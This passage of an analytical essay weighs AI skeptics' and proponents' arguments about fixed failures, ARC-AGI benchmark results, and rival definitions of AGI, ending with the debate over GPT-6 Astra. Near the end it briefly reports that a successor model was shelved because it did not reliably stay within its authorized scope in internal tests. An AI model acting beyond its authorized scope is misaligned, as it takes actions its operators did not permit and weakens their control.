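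Alexander did a small version of this in 2022, when he tried one similar example for each of Marcus's prompts. A better example is Witness, a private set of puzzle games that the developer Guanghan Ning used to check Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 did about as well as two rivals on Witness, and beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

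Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on games of the same genre. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on such games, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The ARC Prize team credits stronger logical reasoning, and saw the model translate games into algebra and work out equations for reflections on its own. Both accounts could be true, because training on similar games might teach a model to reason in ways that help with them.

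ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden to prevent memorization. This works against a model that has stored the solutions to particular games, but less well against a company that trains its model on hundreds of games in the same style. Whether such training counts as cheating depends on the claim being tested. It is a good way to refute the claim that models can't play games like these. But ARC Prize built the benchmark to see how models cope with something unfamiliar, and practicing on similar games makes the hidden ones less unfamiliar.

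An experiment with Duke University shows how much the two abilities can differ. Using a harness that programmers had written by hand for the purpose, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the programmers knew and zero on one they did not. The programmers had solved the first game themselves, and their solution was useless for the second.

### Failures that have lasted

Other failures have lasted longer, but only for a few months so far. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether models can carry out tasks on a computer, the full completion rate was 20.6% in June 2026. That figure may already be too old for a skeptic to cite as a current weakness, since the top score on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose from single digits to 62.7% over the following summer.

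Research is a harder case for proponents because it has no simple answer key. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and judges who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, the agents succeeded at the work a computer can check but failed where an expert's opinion was needed.

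Models also still invent facts, as Alexander concedes. GPT-2 could produce nonsense about four plates of cookies, while a current model is more likely to include a wrong detail in a long, otherwise correct answer. This change makes progress hard to measure. A model's error rate also depends on how obscure the questions are and whether it can look things up, so a lower rate on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

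### Whether the remaining failures are like the old ones

The forecast depends equally on the record of past fixes and on the claim that today's failures are of the same sort as yesterday's, but that claim gets much less attention. One reason to doubt it is that developers may have fixed the easiest failures first.

Suppose models have 100 known weaknesses. Sixty are easy to score, like arithmetic, and developers fix 90% of those each year. The other forty are hard to score, like dull writing, and developers fix 10% of those. After a year they have fixed 58. Only six of the remaining 42 are easy to score, so at the same rates developers will fix about nine of them, or 21%, in the following year. Someone who extrapolated from the first year might have predicted 58%. That forecast is wrong even though nobody cherry-picked the examples, because the first year's fixes left mostly weaknesses that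 are hard to score.

*Infinite midwit*, an essay by a psychologist, gives a reason to think that real weaknesses divide this way. It separates "objective" intelligence, which handles problems with clear boundaries and checkable solutions, from "subjective" intelligence, which handles questions such as how to live a good life. Developers can train the objective kind because they can score it. The essay's main example of the subjective kind is writing. Models produce faultless grammar but lifeless prose. The psychologist writes that "you can't minimize what you can't measure," and what is wrong with the prose is so hard to describe that nobody can put a number on it.

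The explanation is plausible, and it fits what happened to Kirgis and colleagues' research agents. The essay's own evidence for it is much weaker. The psychologist relies on personal taste, the agreement of three other writers, and occasional attempts to get a model to write a post for the blog, but doesn't show the results of those attempts. Readers who know that a computer wrote something may also judge it more harshly. A blind comparison would be better evidence, and it would produce the kind of number that is supposed to be impossible.

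This points to a weakness in the distinction, because whether people can score an ability depends partly on effort. Checking a mathematical proof used to require an expert, but now a program can do it if the proof is written in Lean. Chatbot Arena turned people's preferences into a score, and companies soon trained their models to raise it. That example can also support the skeptic, since pleasing voters is different from writing well. Meta's tuned version of Llama 4 did better at pleasing voters, but no one claimed that it had mastered writing.

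The example with 100 weaknesses also implies that progress should slow as the easy problems run out. On the ARC benchmarks, progress has so far sped up. ARC-AGI-2 scores took more than a year to rise from 3.0% to 92.5%, while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year. The Foundation designs each new test to expose what models still do badly, so the tasks don't seem to be biased toward what models find easy, though they may be biased toward what people can score.

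### How much a track record can predict

If the old and new failures are comparable, the record should count for something. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. If something has happened k times in n tries, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will happen next time is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The reader who tried all 15 of Marcus's old prompts on GPT-4 reported that it got every one right. Laplace's rule would then give a 16-in-17 chance, or 94%, that the next such failure will go away too.

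But OpenAI made most of the 15 fixes in one or two upgrades, so they should not be counted as 15 separate events. If the record contains only two upgrades, GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3 to GPT-4, the rule gives a probability of 3 in 4. That is a good reason to expect improvement, but not nearly enough to treat the matter as settled. The rule also doesn't give a date. The past fixes support both "the next model will fix it" and "some model will fix it by 2050", which are very different forecasts.

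The step from "later systems will fix this" to "nothing essential is missing now" is the weakest in the argument. A failure may go away because the system already had everything it needed and only had to get bigger, or because somebody added an ingredient that was missing. Fixing the failure therefore doesn't prove that nothing was missing, just as getting a car to run by installing a fuel pump doesn't prove that the car never lacked one.

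For example, GPT-5.6 Sol played ARC-AGI-3 badly when it lost its reasoning after each move, and much better once it could keep it. A skeptic who had said in June that the system lacked a usable memory of its own reasoning would have been right about the system under test, and the fix would have confirmed the diagnosis. A proponent could reply that the memory was always available and the testers had turned it off. That reply works for this case, but step-by-step reasoning began as something users added to their prompts, and developers built it into the models later. Chollet's foundation expects developers to build other harness tricks into the models too.

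ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote out the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening and plan its moves. Marcus, who argues for explicit symbols, could fairly take this as a sign that they help with unfamiliar problems. Proponents could answer that the model wrote the symbols itself, so nobody had to build a separate symbolic system and attach it. The result supports Marcus's view that good reasoning requires explicit symbols, but counts against his view that engineers have to add them separately.

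### Testing the comparison with theology

The comparison applies to people who put real intelligence in whatever machines still fail at and have no other reason for choosing that place.

Some skeptics do fit this description. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, complains that critics such as Marcus have ended up "perpetually downplaying" achievements that would have seemed incredible ten years earlier. Hoel isn't a convinced proponent himself, and agrees that the systems he discusses lacked human-like understanding. *Infinite midwit* also comes close. It concedes that AI has got past every previous limit, then names a gap in AI's abilities that it says scaling can't close. But it also says this gap has been there since 2022 and hasn't shrunk, which is different from finding a new gap each year.

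The comparison also has a basic flaw. Believers inferred that God was in a gap because they had no other explanation, but anyone can observe an AI failure by running the prompt. People who succeed at the same task also show that the missing ability exists. A skeptic's position resembles the theological argument only in its diagnosis, the claim that a failure comes from something these systems can never have.

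The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the charge against Marcus and Davis for another reason. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he writes that scientists always need more sensitive instruments and cleverer tests as theories develop, and that Marcus and Davis are providing them. That is a good defense of looking for harder examples. But if critics need ever more sensitive tests to find a weakness that was once obvious to anyone, the weakness has probably become smaller, whereas Marcus claimed in 2022 that it had not changed at all.

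The comparison fits worst when a skeptic has a theory that predicted the failures, and Marcus has some claim to one. In *Deep Learning*, published a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Marcus (2018) set out ten concerns about the technique and argued that it would need help from other methods to reach AGI. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compares language models to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System One, the fast, reflexive kind of thinking, and older symbolic AI to System Two, the slow, deliberate kind. He thinks people use both and machines should too. On this theory, a language model should do well at things people do by reflex and badly at things they have to work out.

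That description fit GPT-3 fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the models that now settle open conjectures, unless training a model to write out its reasoning counts as adding a System Two. Marcus can say that it does, but he would then have to accept that developers built at least part of a System Two by training neural networks, when he had expected them to need something closer to classical AI.

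The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell bases her doubts on how the models learn. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she contrasts people, who actively seek out information, with models that passively predict the next token. Until the summer of 2026, the models did badly at ARC-AGI-3, as one might expect of passive learners, because the player has to explore to learn anything. By September, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. Mitchell's description of the basic training can still be correct, but a model that learned largely by prediction can evidently explore quite well after further training.

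### A theory that rules out AGI altogether

Landgrebe and Smith offer the most ambitious theory of this kind, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument relies on ergodic processes, in which the average for a single case over a long time equals the average over many cases at one moment. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across many players grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. A player who looked only at the average across players would therefore badly misjudge their own prospects.

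Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples. A low average error predicts good results on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems that aren't ergodic, so no collection of past data can represent what happens next. They conclude that machines will never match human abilities such as dialogue and adapting to new situations.

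A list of fixed failures doesn't refute this argument, because the argument never relied on a list of failures. Low training error doesn't guarantee success when future cases differ from the training examples, but that doesn't mean the model will fail. People face the same difficulty, since they too have only the past to learn from and live in the same unpredictable world. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a human being is a complex system, and that mathematics can capture only parts of such a system. Their argument therefore depends mostly on a claim about the limits of mathematical models, and the game of 1.5 and 0.6 does little to support that claim.

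Landgrebe and Smith answer one common objection well. Proponents sometimes cite a theorem that, roughly, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, not that training will find it. Their answer leaves the question open rather than settling it in their favor.

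Even with a theory like theirs, Landgrebe and Smith could begin to retreat. ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to new situations, if only in a very small way, but they could reasonably say that a game with fixed rules is nothing like the open-ended world they have in mind. They already describe language models as partial models of a complex system, and say that programmers can use them very effectively if they review the output carefully. If they answered every new success by saying that it never needed real adaptation, their position would come to resemble the one Bonhoeffer complained about.

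### Scaling of the gaps

Skeptics accused of putting real intelligence in whatever gap is left can reply that proponents can fill any gap with future computers. Whatever a model gets wrong, a proponent can answer that a bigger one will get it right. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar complaint about people who were sure that brain science would one day explain the mind. He called their view "promissory materialism" because it offered a promise in place of an explanation.

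Proponents have made predictions that failed. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus noted in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that no radiologist had been replaced. This is a slightly unfair test of Hinton's prediction, because a program could read scans better than a radiologist and still not do the rest of the job. But Hinton himself had drawn the conclusion about jobs, and Marcus reports that experts had come to think radiology was harder for machines than it looked.

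Marcus's title also looks worse in hindsight. GPT-4 came out a year after he announced the wall, and it answered questions he had been using as evidence. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) reviewed other people's predictions for 2025 and found that the ones based on feelings had done badly. People who disliked AI tended to assume that it was also incompetent. She was almost as critical of people who liked technology and therefore expected it to bring smooth, painless growth.

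The two charges are not quite equal, because proponents have a record of fixed failures and can use it to make forecasts that could be proven wrong. Alberto's extrapolation in July 2026 named a benchmark and a date. It came true early if the 99.9% score counts, but was still undecided in September if only the 62.7% score does. Hinton also gave a date, so Marcus could hold him to it.

The record of fixed failures is better evidence that someone will fix a current failure than that scaling will fix it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether scaling alone fixed a particular failure or whether it took a new idea. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without making the model any bigger, and Anthropic hasn't explained how Opus 5 got so much better at the same games. Proponents who credit every such improvement to scaling make their claim untestable, as do skeptics who treat whatever models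 still fail at as the mark of intelligence.

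## How the standard for general intelligence moves

Long before language models existed, people tended to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. Writers on AI call this the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Reading printed text and recognizing speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now regard programs that do these things as ordinary software.

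In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later explained that he had been talking about intelligence, not AI. AI is a research field, and researchers can reasonably stop working on a problem once somebody has solved it. But if people define intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, no machine can ever have any. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 2002 that the definition shifts because a task loses its mystery once researchers work out how to do it, and people start to describe it as "just computation".

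### What Deep Blue showed

Hofstadter's book also contains a prediction that shows why a standard sometimes has to change. He guessed that a program might someday beat everyone at chess, but only if it had general intelligence. Such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. This was a sensible guess in 1979, when every grandmaster was a person who could do thousands of other things.

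In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined around 200 million positions per second and could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version won one game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter's chess test was a bad one, so he had a good reason to give it up, even if doing so just as machines began to pass it could look like moving the goalposts. A task is a good test of general intelligence if generally intelligent systems usually pass it and narrow systems usually fail. In 1979, nobody had seen a narrow system play chess like a grandmaster. After Deep Blue, a win at chess was almost no evidence that the winner could do anything else.

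Some critics gave a worse reason for discounting the result. They said Deep Blue relied on brute force and had no real understanding. But Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play chess, regardless of how it chose its moves. It would be odd to call a program narrow if it could play chess, translate novels and run a shipping company, even if it did all three by brute force.

### Better tests and higher bars

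A critic who abandons a test may have learned that it was a poor one, or may just want to avoid the conclusion. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, offers some ways to tell. He complains about people who admit that a machine did something impressive and then deny that it counts. He would ask them to name a test result that would change their minds. Somebody has to be able to run the test, passing it has to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal too, and the critic has to name the result before it comes in.

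Gilestro accepts that a single revision can be reasonable, but is more suspicious when the revisions never stop. His example is the New Caledonian crow, which makes hooked tools and can use one tool to fetch another. As evidence accumulated, doubters attributed the crows' behavior to instinct, then to conditioned reflex, then to a specialized adaptation. It took decades for most researchers to accept that crows reason about causes. Gilestro studies insect intelligence and acknowledges that he has a professional stake in how people judge unfamiliar minds.

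Marcus dismisses the Turing test, in which a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell which partner is a machine. His objection may be wrong, but he raised it years before GPT-4.5 did well on the test, so he can't have invented it in response. Johnson reports that researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Marcus had already dismissed the test in 2014, after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. He thought the test rewarded evasion and trickery.

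Gilestro's third condition seems too harsh on Hofstadter, who would fail it because he changed his mind only when he saw the result. He could defend himself by pointing out that the program had none of the other abilities he had expected to come with chess, which anyone could check. Giving the reason in advance is good evidence of honesty, but a critic who didn't can still be right if the machine passes the test and plainly lacks what the test was supposed to detect.

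A critic who rejects a test after machines pass it should also stop counting earlier failures on it as evidence against them. If chess never measured intelligence, then the chess programs that lost to amateurs in the 1960s were no evidence that machines lacked it. Similarly, if a skeptic cited the scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as proof that models can't cope with novelty, then dismissed the games as closed little puzzles in September, they would have to give up at least one of those judgments.

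### Why the tests keep changing

The best defense of a moving standard is that nobody has a complete list of human abilities. Every benchmark covers only what its designers thought of, and they can easily overlook abilities that everyone has. Before 2026, few people would have thought to test whether a system knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. If a system passes every existing test, it makes sense to look for abilities that the tests left out.

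Chollet made this search into a criterion. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC benchmark, he wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the standard stays the same as the tests change. Because the tasks have to be easy for people, a critic can't respond to each success by asking for something only a genius could do. Since Chollet announced the rule before the later ARC tests existed, a proponent can't accuse him of inventing it to explain away the results of those tests.

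A series of tests like this can also show how long gaps in AI capability last compared with earlier ones, which a single test can't. Chollet's team can still find gaps, but they don't last as long. The first ARC benchmark lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 about half a year if one accepts the more generous test settings.

Chollet's criterion has a weakness, though. It requires that finding a failure be "impossible" but sets no limit on how long people may look, and enough attempts will turn up a failure in almost any system. People would fail the same test in reverse, because it is easy to create tasks that a language model can do easily and people find hard, such as summarizing a contract in Welsh, Tamil and Hungarian within a minute. Nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The criterion therefore tests whether a machine has any conspicuous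 gap compared with people. That is worth knowing, but a machine could have a few such gaps and still be very general.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

Some proponents think the search for failure cases has gone on long enough. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) complain that skeptics' hypotheses "retreat before each new success". They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area).

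Chen and his co-authors admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognize clear cases without one. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, despite being superhuman at arithmetic. They therefore agree with skeptics that machines like Deep Blue don't have it either.

They also argue that we judge other people's understanding from accumulated evidence of what they say and do, never by looking inside their heads. Their three tiers of evidence work the same way, and they point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the expert-level results of the best models.

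Much of the comment deals with what general intelligence doesn't require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman abilities. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the more specific answers, and Johnson reports others.

| Supposed requirement | Why Chen and colleagues drop it |
|---|---|
| Not making things up | People also have false memories and biases, and assert them confidently |
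| A body | We would call an alien intelligent if it only sent radio messages |
| Setting its own goals | An oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one |
| A model of the physical world | Being able to say what would happen if things were different is enough |
| Speed and profitability | These may result from general intelligence but don't define it |

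A skeptic who demands perfection is asking more of machines than of people, since no person is perfect. But nearly everyone sets goals and learns from a few examples, so requiring machines to do the same holds them to an ordinary human standard. Chen and colleagues need a separate argument for dropping those requirements.

The chess example is also a weak argument. Most people would guess that the master who needed only a year has the quicker mind, even though the two play equally well. Chollet argued in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that developers can produce skill at any one task with enough practice data, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. If he is right, learning from few examples is close to what intelligence is, and a model that needs far more words than any child hears has a serious deficit.

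### What the critics answered

Several philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous within days. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted during the argument. It begins with the tasks humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving around in the world, Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Will Conner made a similar complaint about goals. He thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example barely addresses this.

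Chen and colleagues can answer that their definition covers "almost all" cognitive tasks, which allows for exceptions. But if the exceptions include every task that requires a body, a goal of one's own or quick learning, the definition covers roughly the ability to answer almost any question as well as a person. Current models may well have that ability, but it is less than the starting definition suggests.

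The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the definition itself. He wrote that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible input could, in principle, handle any task done by keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because covering every text of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols would take about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this, because he only wants to show that behavior doesn't guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but real models can't work like his table. Gilestro points out that the open model Llama 3.1 70B is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text, so it can't have stored all of it, though it could still have memorized particular passages.

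Maudlin's comparison with fruit is more persuasive. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that a large team has spent years making fake apples. In the same way, he argues, we may infer intelligence from a person's conversation but not from a chatbot's, because we know engineers built the chatbot to converse that way. This is a good reason to demand more evidence of intelligence from a chatbot than from a person. But a shopper can still test the apple by cutting it open or planting its seeds, and a chatbot that also settles open problems in mathematics has similarly passed a harder test than conversation.

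Gilestro challenges Maudlin's view with a thought experiment in which the same language model arrives on a probe from another solar system and nobody knows who made it or how. He thinks many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. Maudlin would be more willing too if a living alien had produced the behavior, because an alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. They disagree mainly about how much a system's history should count once a lot is known about what it can do.

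In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that Nature published in reply, Vannacci (2026) gives a system's origins even more weight. He argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But we know that a language model works by predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains its behavior without mentioning intelligence. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

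This comes close to the attitude that Brooks described, where an ability stops counting as soon as someone can explain it. It also overstates what people know about these models. Engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing what it learned. Gilestro describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Inside the model, they found a representation of the board and the pieces on it. "It predicts the next move" is a true description of this model, but it leaves out how the model makes its predictions.

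Other critics rejected the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the question in Chen and colleagues' title with yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind the robots of science fiction. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism has no reason to accept their conclusion, however well the models perform.

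### Marcus and his co-authors reply

Marcus and two colleagues, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioral scientist Valerio Capraro, answered in a short letter to Nature and a longer essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the essay, they reply that it was the proponents who moved the standard. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people who wanted to announce AGI replaced this over time with high scores on benchmarks or with economic output.

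The essay's best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but for different reasons. When the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when the researchers told them the evidence was uncertain. A benchmark that scored only the verdicts would have missed this difference in behavior, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers.

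Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to people who redefine AGI in economic terms, but they cite economic evidence against AGI themselves, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also quote mathematicians who thought that AI had solved Erdős problems mainly by recombining known techniques. That was a fair description in February 2026, but the unit distance result came three months later.

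They also cite a 2007 definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as an example of the original standard. Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π, which can be any system that acts and receives rewards, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. An agent scores high by doing well in many environments, and mastering one game adds almost nothing.

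This supports the claim that generality was central from the start. But the definition sets no passing score, so it can only be used to compare systems. Nobody can compute the score either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula also depends only on what an agent achieves, so an agent that reached a score by "statistical approximation" would be exactly as intelligent as one that reached the same score by reasoning. On this point the proponents are closer to the 2007 definition than Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who argue at length that behavior isn't enough to establish intelligence.

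### Lowering the bar

Even so, there are clear cases of people lowering the standard or doing without one. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, formerly of Google, published the essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". Models at the time still got everyday questions wrong and could not reliably carry out long tasks. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) also recalls that in September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced, possibly as a joke, that AGI "has been achieved internally", and took it back within hours.

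Marcus, in *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, shows how a small change of wording can lower the standard. He had proposed that AGI should be flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He contrasts this with a looser standard that only requires a system to beat most untrained people most of the time. A system might meet the looser standard for bookkeeping if it did better than 80% of people who had never studied it, even if it made a serious mistake in one set of accounts out of five. But no business would employ it, and few people would say that it keeps books as well as a human bookkeeper.

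The definition can also change for financial reasons. In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A very good advertising program might meet that standard even if a machine as clever as Einstein did not. The standard measures something different from the older ones, so it isn't exactly a lower bar.

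The signs that a standard was raised unfairly can also show that it was lowered unfairly. Chen and colleagues had a principled reason for dropping the requirement of perfection, because no human meets it, and that reason would have been just as good before any model existed. A company that adopts an easier definition after its product has failed the old one is harder to defend.

### One system, several verdicts

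One way to stop the standard from moving is to write it down in detail. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by how well they perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI at least matches an unskilled person, a "Competent" one the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging and judged that no system had yet reached Competent.

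Two recent papers describe this result differently. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that the leading models were at the Emerging AGI level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they were competent narrow systems and had not reached any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues did rate the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, which may explain the confusion. But they classified ChatGPT overall as Emerging AGI, a label that a proponent could cite as evidence of AGI, while a skeptic could object that it had not reached the Competent level.

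*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a well-established psychological theory of human abilities to divide this standard into ten areas worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

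That zero is hard to interpret. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. A commenter on Daily Nous similarly compared language models to patients with memory disorders, who don't necessarily lack general intelligence. Still, memory alone doesn't explain GPT-5's overall score, since full marks for storage would have raised it only to 67%.

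The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert surveyed expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Alexander, whose definition covers only 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gave even odds of AGI by 2034. Part of the 16-year gap comes from the different definitions, and part is probably disagreement about AI itself.

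| Definition | What a system has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" | Equal an unskilled person across many non-physical tasks | ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Equal the median skilled adult across such tasks | No system qualified in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% |
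| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all human cognitive tasks, with breadth and depth | Leading models qualified by February 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Expected around 2050 |

GPT-4 shows the problem most clearly. Morris and colleagues classified it as an Emerging AGI when it powered ChatGPT in 2023, but it scored only about a quarter of what Hendrycks and his co-authors require. Nobody had to change a standard to produce these different verdicts, and someone who accepted every measurement could still defend either one.

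### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The same thing happened on a larger scale when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) takes its headline from the company's launch briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI had been created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he also said he believed Astra met the bar for AGI, and that Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier.

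OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim that Astra meets this definition. The materials reported that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow.

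People might not score 100% either, so those scores don't show that Astra falls short of the Charter. Nor do they establish that it outperforms people at most valuable work, much of which is physical. A model without a body can't build a house or look after a patient. The Charter's definition doesn't say that it leaves out physical jobs, and if it includes them, the case for calling Astra a general intelligence looks weak by OpenAI's own standard.

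Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 under the more generous settings gave proponents a stronger case. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called the model "a meaningful step change". But the Foundation denied that the score proved AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the outside world. This position was consistent with Chollet's criterion, which had always required more than a score on one benchmark. The Foundation would need to find that it could no longer design another such test.

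Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, without defining it or giving further evidence. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Marcus's reply that such announcements only confuse the debate, and that Astra still falls short of the conventional definitions of AGI. Marcus granted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but he saw no evidence that its ability was general.

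Marcus was applying much the same standard he had proposed years before, so the charge of raising the standard doesn't fit him well here. But his standard doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be or how many kinds of work it has to cover. He can fairly reject Huang's announcement for lacking a definition, but a proponent who wanted to prove him wrong with Astra would not know what score it needed.

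At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Marcus's definition of AGI includes reliability, so for him these results would count against calling the model AGI. Chen and colleagues don't require a system to follow instructions dependably, any more than we require it of people, so by their definition a model too unreliable to release could still be generally intelligent.

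## Whether either position can be proved wrong

Marcus can fairly reject an announcement of AGI that doesn't define the term, but his own standard has no passing score, so it is hard to know what would prove him wrong. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it.

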